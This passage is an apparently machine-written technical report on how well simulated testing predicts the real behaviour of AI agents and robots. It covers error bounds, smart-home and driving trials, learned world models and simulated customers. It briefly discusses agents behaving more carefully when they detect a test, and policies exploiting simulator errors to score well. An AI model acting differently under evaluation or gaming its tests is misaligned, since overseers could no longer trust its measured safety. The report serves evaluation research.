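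The step-by-step argument still works when outputs are random, provided the simulated world gives every possible response with the same probability as the real one. The agent's pass rate then carries over, but a single pass in simulation does not guarantee a pass in deployment. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time will usually pass one test, but it has only a 43% chance of passing eight in a row. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, similarly distinguish between succeeding at a task and succeeding consistently over repeated trials. They add that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so even repeated trials of one script may be a poor guide to how an agent will handle a customer who phrases the request differently.

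The agent may also react to the test itself. A brake program reads only its sensors, so the simulated car doesn't need paint. But any of the text a language model receives can affect what it does. If the model takes some detail as a sign of a test, it may follow the shop's rules more carefully than it would with a real customer. If the simulated text were indistinguishable from real text, the model would have no basis for behaving differently. This is one reason OpenAI's researchers start some tests from real conversations, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains.

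### Agreement, and the passes that mislead

Where the argument doesn't apply, developers can still measure how often simulated verdicts hold. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on smart-home devices, defines two quantities for this. Both assume that the tester draws scenarios from a stated mix, runs each one in simulation and on the target, and checks the same requirement both times.

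Verdict fidelity = P(simulated verdict = real verdict)

False clearance risk = P(real failure | simulated pass)

The vertical bar means "given", so false clearance risk counts only the scenarios that passed in simulation. Zhan and colleagues leave a pair out of both formulas if the evidence for either verdict is missing. They report how many pairs they left out, because a tester could otherwise improve the figures by discarding awkward cases.

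Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios both ways, with these results:

| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 912 | 48 | 960 |
| Failed in simulation | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The verdicts agree in 912 + 32 = 944 scenarios, so verdict fidelity is 94.4%. False clearance risk is 48/960, or 5%. Despite these figures, the simulator cleared 48 of the 80 real failures, or 60%.

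Verdict fidelity is high here mainly because most scenarios pass anyway. A useless simulator that passed every scenario would still agree with reality in 920 cases, a fidelity of 92%. Its false clearance risk would be 8%, and the benefit of the simulated test is that it lowers this risk to 5%.

Average scores are even less informative, because false clearances and false failures cancel out. Liu and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as the simulated score minus the real score, which here is 96% − 92%, or four percentage points, even though 56 individual verdicts were wrong. If the simulator had wrongly failed 48 scenarios instead of 8, the gap would have been zero, with the same 48 false clearances.

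The figures also depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are ordinary refunds. Of these, 880 pass in simulation, but 8 of those fail in reality. The other 100 involve a fault at the payment company. Of these, 80 pass in simulation, but 40 of those fail in reality. If such faults become twice as common after release, false clearance risk rises from 5% to about 9.2%, although neither the agent nor the simulator has changed.

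The result can also depend on when the tester reads it. A refund may look complete when the tool returns "accepted" but fail the next day. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat each figure as valid only for the scenario mix, requirement, reading time and equipment that produced it, so a developer who changes any of these has to measure again.

### How small errors accumulate

An agent's task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the simulated environment can differ from the real one at each call. Suppose each simulated response has a 0.1% chance of differing from the real response, regardless of what happened earlier. The chance that a run of *n* steps contains at least one difference is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 4.9% for 50 steps and 63% for 1,000 steps.

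A departure does not always change the outcome. If the real order lookup times out once and the agent retries, it gets the same record a few seconds later. But if the refund tool times out after sending the money, retrying pays the customer twice. If only one departure in 20 affects the verdict, the chance that a 1,000-step run contains such a departure is 4.9%, compared with 63% for a departure of any kind.

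Departures may also cluster. A rate of 0.1% per step gives an average of 0.05 departures per 50-step run. If one badly simulated tool causes them all, and each affected run contains five, only 1% of runs are affected. But more tests with the same simulator won't reveal the problem, because the simulated tool is wrong in the same way each time.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning*, proved the simulation lemma, a general result about such errors. They studied programs that learn an approximate model of their surroundings and use it to plan. The model consists of a set of states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each state. According to the lemma, if every probability and reward in the model is close enough to its true value, any policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns nearly the same reward over *T*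 steps in the model as in reality.

To keep the difference in reward below ε, the lemma requires errors no larger than a constant times (ε/(*NTG*))², where *N* is the number of states, *T* is the length of the run and *G* is the largest possible return. If *G* stays the same, a run twice as long needs a model four times as accurate. The lemma justifies the idea that a good enough simulator gives good enough predictions, but the formula is no practical help for a language-model agent, because each state would include the whole conversation and everything in the shop's database, making *N* astronomically large.

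*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a more useful form that does not depend on the number of states. For each state, Lobel and Parr add up the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state. If this sum is never more than ε, the simulated and real distributions of states overlap by at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after *t* steps. The example above corresponds to ε/2 = 0.001, which gives an overlap of at least 95.1% after 50 steps and 36.8% after 1,000.

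If the verdict depends only on the final state, the simulated and real pass rates can differ by at most the part that does not overlap. An agent that passes 96% of 50-step tasks in simulation would therefore pass at least 91.1% of them in reality. For 1,000-step tasks, the guarantee falls to about 33%. Even the 50-step guarantee requires the 0.1% limit to hold in every situation the agent could reach, and a developer cannot calculate that limit without a specification of the world.

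Earlier versions of the lemma overstated how much error accumulates because they counted the same error in full at every step, even after the two distributions had completely separated. If an agent can earn one point per step for 3,000 steps, with the same 0.1% error, Lobel and Parr's older formula allows the predicted total to be wrong by up to about 4,500 points, which is more than the agent can earn. The newer formula allows up to about 2,050.

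No tighter general bound is possible, because the error can be as large as this one allows. Lobel and Parr prove this with two worlds, one in which the agent earns a point at every step and another in which it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. In the worst case, then, the departures cannot be undone. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, writes the lemma as an exact equation that multiplies the error in the transition probabilities by the value of what comes afterwards. If the simulated and real responses lead to equally good futures, as with the repeated order lookup, the difference between them adds nothing to the error.

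### What a clean test record can rule out

Even a perfect simulator cannot show that an agent never fails. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the tests rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For *n* tests without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

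Detecting rare failures takes very large samples. A failure that happens once in ten million tasks has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million trials, and a 95% chance of appearing in about 30 million. A released agent that handles ten million tasks a day will fail this way about once a day. Williams and colleagues, who could draw on real conversations, set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a higher rate takes about 100,000 conversations without an instance.

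The tests also have to be independent. A developer who runs ten scenarios 100 times each has 1,000 results, but they cover only ten situations. A failure is recorded only if the grader detects it, so Williams and colleagues treat the audit's sensitivity as a separate problem from sample size.

The sampling limit applies only to the failure rate in simulation, so simulator error must be added to it. With 1,000 clean tests of 50 steps each and the 0.1% error from above, a developer could conclude only that the real failure rate is below roughly 0.3% + 4.9% = 5.2%. A million more tests in the same simulator would nearly eliminate the 0.3% but leave the 4.9% unchanged. Reducing the 4.9% would require a more accurate simulator or trials on the target.

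Trials on the target are usually slow or expensive, so estimates of false clearance risk tend to be rough. If five of 100 simulated passes fail on the target, the estimate is 5%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

### Validity for a purpose

In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Sargent (2013) argues that developers should build a model for a specific purpose and judge its validity for that purpose. If the model is meant to answer several questions, they have to establish its validity for each one. The FLASH simulators, for example, were better suited to predicting trends than running times. A model may also be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another.

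Sargent recommends deciding, before building the model or very early in its development, how accurate it must be for its purpose. For the shop, this might mean deciding that, for refunds under $200, no more than 1% of simulated passes may fail in reality. A developer who chooses the limit after seeing the results can always find one that the simulator meets.

A simulation model is invalid for its purpose if it is too inaccurate under any one set of the intended conditions. But accuracy under many sets of conditions does not guarantee accuracy under the rest. Testers stop when they have enough confidence, and Sargent notes that each further gain in confidence usually costs more and adds less value.

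The team that built a simulation model often judges its validity, but Sargent thinks it is better to leave that decision to the model's users or, for large projects, to an independent third party. An AI developer that builds both an agent and its simulated environment, and then judges the result, is using the approach Sargent likes least.

### Conformance theory for physical systems

The original carry-over argument requires the two systems to behave identically. A physical system never exactly matches its simulation. For example, a real brake's pressure differs slightly from the simulated pressure and rises slightly earlier or later. Engineers have therefore developed conformance theory, which defines when two systems are close enough for results to carry over. *Model conformance for cyber-physical systems* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2019) surveys various such definitions and advises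 on choosing one.

Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a collaboration between Arizona State University and Toyota, use a tolerance τ for time and a tolerance ε for values. Two runs are close if, for every output of either system, the other produces an output within ε of it less than τ earlier or later. The systems conform if this holds for every permitted input and starting state. (The full definition also limits the length of the run and the number of times the system changes mode, for example by shifting gear.)

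Suppose a brake must reach 85 bar within five milliseconds, and its simulator matches the real brake to within two milliseconds and one bar. If the simulated brake always reaches 86 bar within three milliseconds, the real one always reaches 85 bar within five. The engineer sets a stricter requirement in simulation to allow for the simulator's error.

The method of Abbas and colleagues assumes that the tester can give both systems the same inputs and starting conditions, observe their outputs and measure the distance between those outputs. It also assumes that every input produces an output. Their software then searches for an input that makes the outputs differ too much for the systems to conform. If it finds none, the evidence for conformance is only probabilistic, because the search may have missed one.

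Comparing the real system's complete outputs with the simulator's can catch undesirable behaviour that a simpler check against requirements would miss. Abbas and colleagues argue that nobody writes down all the requirements of a complex system. A car engine may meet every stated limit and still behave badly in a way the specification does not mention. The refund agent's grader has the same gap, because it checks the order file but not whether the agent insulted the customer.

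Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend the theory to systems with random behaviour. They require the distance between the two outputs to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 2% and the simulated brake meets the stricter requirement 99% of the time, the real brake meets the original one at least 97% of the time. Qin and colleagues reject a definition that only compares how often the two systems satisfy a requirement, because systems with equal success rates may behave completely differently. The earlier example, with a gap of zero and 48 false clearances, shows the same weakness.

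This version of conformance requires knowing how likely each input is. That may be reasonable for sensor noise or variation between parts, but not for a malicious user, who chooses inputs deliberately. For unknown inputs, Qin and colleagues use a stricter definition in which the limit must hold even for the worst input.

The theory fits AI agents badly because there is no scale for the distance between two conversations, as there is for the distance between 85 and 86 bar. "The refund has gone through" and "The refund has not gone through" differ by one word but have opposite consequences, while two very different emails may amount to the same decision. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the theory's guarantees are unavailable for "semantic, stochastic agent traces", and instead measure how often verdicts agree.

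### Simulators that learn from data

In some tests, the simulator is itself an AI model. A world model learns from recordings how an environment responds to actions, and can then generate new scenes, such as video of a road as a self-driving car steers along it. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that this reverses the usual situation, in which engineers test an untrusted program in a simulator they have already checked. A user simulator raises a similar problem because a language model generates the customer's replies.

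Such a model is reliable only for the kinds of action in its training data. Human drivers rarely steer towards oncoming traffic, so a world model trained on their journeys has little basis for predicting what happens if a faulty driving program does so. Testers most need the simulator to be accurate in cases like this.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence:

| Level | What the developer has to show |
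|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results |
| L2 | The simulator reacts correctly within stated conditions and for a stated length of run, and detects and refuses cases outside them |
| L3 | Testers can detect failures outside those conditions and tell whether the simulator or the tested program caused them |
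| L4 | Within the stated conditions, measured results in simulation correlate with results in reality |

A simulated pass counts as evidence that a system is safe only at L4. L0 does not support that conclusion, and when Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, the one that produced the more realistic video was worse at following the commanded actions. They derived the five levels mainly from first principles and older safety standards, and have not yet shown that the levels are in the right order or are sufficient together. There is also no general method for detecting when a world model has left the conditions it learned from.

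A correlation is also limited evidence, because it would be perfect even if every agent scored exactly ten points lower in reality than in simulation. The simulator would rank the agents correctly, but a developer deciding whether to release one would still need to know how many of its simulated passes fail on the target.

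## The same tasks run in simulation and on physical equipment

For SimVerity, published in August 2026, Zhan and colleagues counted such failures by sending the same commands to simulated and real smart-home devices. The simulated home was SimuHome, a public test environment for household AI agents. The real home ran Home Assistant, a program that passes commands to lamps, sensors and other devices and records their state.

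### A camera as an independent check

Home Assistant's record of a lamp's state can be wrong, so the team also pointed a camera at the lamps. At the start of each session, they checked that they could tell on from off in the camera's images. They took five frames in each state, after the light had settled, and compared the median brightness for on and off. The medians had to differ by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the typical variation between frames. Suppose the medians are 120 and 40, and frames typically vary by 2 units. The difference is 80, which exceeds both limits (10 and 40), so the camera passes. For the rest of the session, any brightness above the midpoint between the two medians, also 80, counts as on.

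Daylight often spoiled this check. The camera's exposure drifted during the first pilot session. Later, the midday sun left too little contrast between lamps that were on and lamps that were off, and at dusk the camera could not distinguish one lamp's light from another's. The team discarded these sessions because counting a trial without usable evidence as agreement would have made the simulator look better than it was.

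### One command, four verdicts

In the 240 main lamp trials, a fixed script switched the lamps on and off, with no AI agent involved. Each trial had a preset read time, which was how long after the command the result had to be right. The shortest was 0.05 seconds. SimuHome met all four requirements in every trial, but the real lamps did not.

| Requirement | What had to be true | Failures on the real lamps, out of 240 |
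|---|---|---|
| Completion | The new state was already in place when the command returned as finished | 240 |
| Reported state | Home Assistant's record showed the new state at the read time | 20 |
| Visible effect | The camera showed the new state at the read time | 42 |
| Settled outcome | The lamp ended up in the right state | 0 |

One command can produce all these verdicts because its effects happen at different times. Suppose the script switches a lamp off and the read time is 0.1 seconds. The command returns as finished after 0.01 seconds, while the record still shows the lamp as on, so completion fails. The record changes at 0.06 seconds, so reported state passes. The lamp fades gradually and doesn't drop below the camera's dividing line until 0.2 seconds, so visible effect fails. A few seconds later the lamp is off, so the settled outcome passes. With a read time of 0.05 seconds,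 reported state would have failed too.

The measured failures follow this pattern. All 20 failures of reported state occurred at the shortest read time. The visible failures occurred only when the script switched a lamp off, at read times of up to a quarter of a second.

SimuHome was right about the lamp's settled state 240 times out of 240, which is enough for someone who just wants the lamp off before going to bed. The early failures matter when an agent checks the lamp immediately after sending a command. If it reads the old state, it may conclude that the command failed and send it again. Repeating "turn off" is harmless, but repeating "toggle" would turn the lamp back on. The gap resembles the missing wait for the pressure sensor, where the simulated device was ready too soon. Zhan and colleagues used lamps because a wrong pass does no damage there. They are mainly concerned about equipment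 such as a space heater on a smart plug, where the agent may have little information besides the plug's reported state.

Home Assistant's records for some devices stayed wrong for much longer. When someone switched on a television without using Home Assistant, its record stayed out of date for at least about 160 seconds in the two cases the team could time most cleanly. Opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded changes instead of the expected 40. An agent counting door openings from these records would get a badly wrong number, even if it waited a little longer before reading them.

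The team then let AI agents choose the commands. An agent that writes a plan and then carries it out took the intended action in all 32 physical trials. Completion failed in all 32 trials, visible effect in 12, reported state in 4 and settled outcome in none. These results were similar to the script's. A second agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, took the intended action in only 23 of 32 trials. It took a different action in six and no action in three. This fell short of the 80% match the team had required, so they calculated no failure rates for the second agent.

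A simulated trial and a real one can only be compared if the agent does the same thing in both, and an agent may not. Engineers testing firmware rarely have this difficulty. In further tests run only on simulators, agents using a small open model followed the intended scenario in 52% to 88% of trials with the team's two home-made harnesses, and in every trial with a ready-made harness. Replacing the small model with Grok 4.5 raised the rate to 100% for one of the home-made harnesses. But that change also replaced the provider and its serving software, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

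### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues used 1,070 pairs of verdicts to build a risk profile that helps developers judge in advance which simulated passes to distrust. They grouped the pairs by requirement, by the chain of devices involved, and by features such as whether a lamp was switching on or off. If *k* of a group's *n* simulated passes had failed on the real devices, they estimated the group's risk as (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1). Four failures in ten passes give 4.5/11, or 41%. No failures in ten give 4.5%, which is more sensible than zero after so few trials.

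The team finalized the profile before testing it on a chain they had never measured physically, in which a door sensor switches on a lamp. Where the profile had no matching group, they used a broader one, following rules also set in advance. The passes in this test came from Home Assistant connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The test therefore shows how well the profile predicts failures when real devices replace virtual ones, which is a smaller change than going from a simulator to a home.

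The score was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 40% chance of failure scores 0.36 if the failure occurs and 0.16 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | First 3 sessions (36 trials) | Next 8 sessions (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% risk for every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Simple baseline: one rate for each device chain and read time | 0.162 | 0.200 |
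| Lookup of each device's measured delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Assuming that tasks that passed in simulation would also pass on physical equipment gave the worst forecasts. Over the 132 trials, the reported-state requirement failed 53 times and the visible-effect requirement 38 times, while the settled-outcome requirement again never failed. The profile beat the simple baseline, which ignores the requirement, in all eleven sessions. The per-device lookup beat the profile in seven of the last eight sessions, when the team controlled the light with curtains. In the first three sessions, under natural light, the profile scored better than the lookup, but the difference could be due to chance.

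Zhan and colleagues suggest that memorised delays work best when conditions are stable and that the profile's structure helps when conditions change, but they have not tested this. For now, a developer who can time each device in a stable setting should probably just use the memorised delays.

Eleven wins out of eleven is also weaker evidence than it sounds. All the sessions took place in one home with one chain of devices, and six of the eight controlled sessions produced the same twelve results. The team calculated a probability of 0.0039 (½⁸) for winning all eight by chance, but that assumes the sessions were independent, and they were too nearly identical for that.

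### A second simulator and two more sites

To check the first simulator's results, the team ran the scenarios from 160 of the recorded lamp trials in S5-HES, a second public simulator. S5-HES advances time in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not be used to test reported state or visible effect at 0.05 seconds. The two simulators gave the same result on every test that could be run in both, including the tests that passed in simulation but failed in the real home.

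With SimuHome alone, 30 of 160 passes on visible effect were false (18.75%). Requiring a pass from both simulators reduced this to 21 of 120 (17.5%), but only because the second simulator returned no result for 40 of the trials, including nine of the false passes. It rejected none of the false passes. Two simulators that both omit a lamp's delay will agree, just as a peripheral model and firmware agree when engineers wrote both from the same faulty manual.

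At two other sites, an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials, without a physical witness), the team found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled outcome. The software for the relay-controlled lamps there changes its record only after the device confirms the change. The team did not test the risk profile at these sites. It also could not measure visible effect at short read times, which had failed 42 times in the first home, because the cameras could not time events shorter than a second. The results at these sites depend on how the software reports a device's state, and the 42 failures depend on how quickly the first home's lamps went dark, so neither gives a rate for homes in general.

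### A robot that learned to slide along walls

Robotics researchers had made similar comparisons years earlier, mostly with average scores. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation programs on a small wheeled robot. They placed cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into a simulator called Habitat. Each program drove five routes in each of three box layouts, three times in the room and three times in the scan, for a total of 810 runs. The physical runs took 40.5 hours, whereas the team could repeat the simulated ones in under a minute.

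In the first comparison, nearly every program reached its goal almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two rates was only 0.18. A second score, which also rewards short routes, gave a correlation of 0.60. Even so, 9 of the 36 possible pairs of programs ranked in the opposite order on the robot. A recent public competition in Habitat had used much the same settings, so its winners might not have won on this robot.

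Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along it. Habitat then measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. Programs trained by trial and error learned to exploit this, and some of their routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something. One program that used an ordinary camera scored 0.80 in the simulator and 0.61 on the robot. With sliding switched off, its simulated score fell to 0.64.

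Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that best matched the robot, trying sliding on and off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best match, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for the route score from 0.603 to 0.875, and reduced the swapped pairs from nine to five. The model of the movement errors was probably wrong, because including them should have made the simulation more realistic, but the match was best without them.

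The team chose the settings using the same nine programs and room that produced the improved figures, so the figures probably overstate how well the simulator predicts physical results. They are also imprecise because they are based on only nine programs. A standard 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.4 to 0.97.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) checked the verdicts of individual tests, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs. In the scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops and walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A test counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

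The team chose seven cases and repeated them on a test track in California with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. Setup took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and 93.3% of those predicted to be safe were safe. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing what to test on the track, but the evidence for using it to clear the car as safe is much weaker. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, one was unsafe, a rate of 6.7% with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 32%. The team also picked the cases deliberately, so this rate does not describe ordinary traffic.

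In the false clearance, the simulated car also passed the test by a wide margin, staying 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. In another case with a simulated distance of 5.45 metres, one real run passed with only 29 centimetres to spare. Under conformance theory, the limit should be stricter in simulation to allow for the simulator's error, but here it would have had to be more than twice the real limit.

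Some of the difference came from the track equipment. A person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and the car did not always start in exactly the right place. To separate these effects from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues took measurements from four track runs and used them to simulate each run five more times. The worst mismatch between real and simulated paths was still 5 to 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4 because the driving software did not behave identically each time.

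In the collision, the car's software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The most common cause of the unsafe runs, however, was that the software kept switching between giving way and going first.

### Robots tested in generated video

Building a conventional simulator for each new kitchen or workshop takes a lot of work. Since 2025, many robotics teams have instead used world models as learned simulators. The model generates what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, the robot's policy uses those images to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats. An early version, described in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), ranked policies correctly and imitated arm movements well, but was less accurate when the robot handled objects.

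Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a version of the company's Veo video model as the simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They compared eight policies for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes in a particular compartment of a box. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

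The team also used an image editor to add things the policies had not seen in training, then rebuilt those scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce performance most, a coloured cloth in the background less, and stray soft toys least. The simulator also revealed some dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props. When the aim is to find dangerous behaviour, a realistic failure is useful even if the simulator is poor, because someone can check it on the robot before acting on it.

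Several later studies report even closer agreement between simulated and real scores. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies from a public robot leaderboard in a learned simulator and got a correlation of 0.989 with the real results. A vision-language model gave 0 to 5 points for progress, and could give credit for what the robot had done before the simulated video went wrong. That makes the ranking more reliable, but the points don't measure how often a policy completes its task.

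*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares success rates in simulation and on physical equipment for six policies, in 90 sessions each, and reports a correlation of 0.983. Its simulator received the first image and the sequence of actions for each session. The policies therefore did not have to react to generated images, which removed one way for errors to build up.

The study also measures ranking errors, using the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These differences are then averaged over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator has swapped the last two, whose real success rates differ by five points, so the result is (0 + 5 + 5)/3,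 or 3.3 points. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.2 points.

Simulated scores can be too low or too high. Veo made tasks too hard, while both simulators compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them too easy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores that correlate strongly with real ones on four tasks but are slightly higher. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), concludes that predicted success rates help to rank policies but do not always match real ones. The evidence so far therefore supports using these simulators to choose between policies, but gives little support for using them to estimate a policy's real success rate.

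The same seems to hold for cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the carmaker's report on its own system, compares six versions of a driving policy and finds that they rank in the same order in the learned simulator as in real vehicles, both for dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and for braking too late (−0.84). Negative correlations are consistent with a matching order only if the two scales run in opposite directions.

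### Why rankings survive errors, and when they don't

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, explain the pattern algebraically. They write each policy's real score as its simulated score plus an error. The error in the difference between two policies' scores is then the difference between their errors, so any error they share cancels out. The errors cancel best when the policies get into similar situations and the simulator makes the same mistakes in them.

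They tested this on 45 policies for each of two animated figures, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker, using a conventional simulator in place of reality. The learned simulator ranked about 98% of the cheetah pairs and 90% of the walker pairs correctly. Choosing the best policy was harder. For the walker, the average loss from picking the policy the simulator ranked first rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale when the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. With more candidates, one is more likely to look best because of a lucky error. The cheetah results did not show this effect.

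High correlations also depend on which policies and tasks a study includes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates. This matters because developers usually want to compare successive versions of a policy, which are harder to tell apart than a good policy and a very poor one. In *X2Real* (2026), which uses a conventional simulator, the correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 for all tasks. On one task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the robot succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the way it succeeded differed between the two settings.

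The least encouraging results come from *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in seven learned simulators, mostly using a conventional simulator as the reference. The correlation with the reference, calculated for each task and then averaged, was 0.597 for the best simulator and between −0.307 and 0.260 for the other six. Repeating the reference runs gave 0.942. Three of the five policies were versions of one model trained on different amounts of data, so the comparison was closer to the one a developer usually makes. This may partly explain the gap between these results and correlations of 0.98.

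### Failures that turn into successes

A simulator's overall scores can match the reference scores even when the policy fails at different stages. Zhang and colleagues recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. In one task, where the robot had to sort blocks by size, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In one learned simulator, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on that simulator would try to improve placing, although grasping caused most of the failures in the reference runs.

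They also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. One policy picked up a bottle in every reference run when the bottle was turned by 60 degrees, and in none when it was turned by 80. Four of the seven learned simulators predicted that the extra turn would raise the success rate, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change. This error is serious in a safety test because it makes the policy look reliable in the conditions where it fails.

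A likely cause is the training data, which consists largely of successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the movements in successful recordings of a robot arm moving a cup, for instance by opening the gripper too early. They ran the altered movements on the real arm to see which failed, then gave the same movements to a learned simulator. After extra training on successful demonstrations alone, the simulator generated an ending that looked like success for 27 of 30 movements that had failed on the real arm. Extra training on the altered runs, including the failures, reduced this to 10 of 30.

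On a set of conventionally simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the repair cut the share of failures that the learned simulator rated as successes from 80% to 30%, but raised the share of successes that it rated as failures from 31% to 38%. On another group of tasks, the simulator made few false passes only because it rated almost everything as a failure, both before and after the repair.

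In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven video models. They joined 324,000 generated segments into longer runs and had people grade these against recordings of real robots. How well a model worked as a simulator for testing robots depended mainly on whether its video kept following the robot's commands over a long run, and much less on how realistic the video looked over a short one.

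### Training against the simulator's mistakes

Training in a simulator rewards a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors, as the wall-sliding programs did. A policy that has never run there can benefit from those errors only by accident. Learned simulators have many more such errors because nobody wrote down their physics. *WoVR* (2026) shows a generated video in which a robot grasps an object, although the same movements fail in reality. A policy trained on such videos learns to repeat those movements.

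In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy learned to hold its hand some distance from a box and pull the box closer with what the paper calls an "invisible force". The problem was less visible in *PlayWorld* (2026), where policies trained in the learned simulator often worked well on the real robot, but with prolonged training their simulated results kept improving while real success fell. Ariq and Ahmad further trained ten policies for each of their animated figures inside the learned simulator, and the policies' average scores in the reference simulator dropped by 22 and 29 points. Scores in the learned simulator did not rise on average, so a developer watching for suspiciously good results would have seen nothing unusual.

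The team with the humanoid robot corrected the invisible force in its simulator by running the failing policy on the real robot. The real box did not move, and the team added those recordings to the simulator's training data. The simulated box then stayed still too. This method requires a real robot and a failure that is safe to repeat, and it corrects only errors that a policy has already exposed.

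## Simulated users, simulated services and automatic grading

Most AI agents work entirely in software. Tests of these agents use substitutes for the person making the request, the services the agent calls, and whoever decides whether the work was good enough. Researchers have compared each substitute with what it replaces, but rarely more than one at a time.

### Simulated customers and real ones

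The best evidence on user simulators comes from τ-bench, a public set of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. It works much like the kettle test, with a simulated user and a program that checks the database at the end.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent in all its experiments was GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. On the shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise the agent's measured success rate by almost nine percentage points just by changing the simulated customer. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or its training data may have included the tasks.

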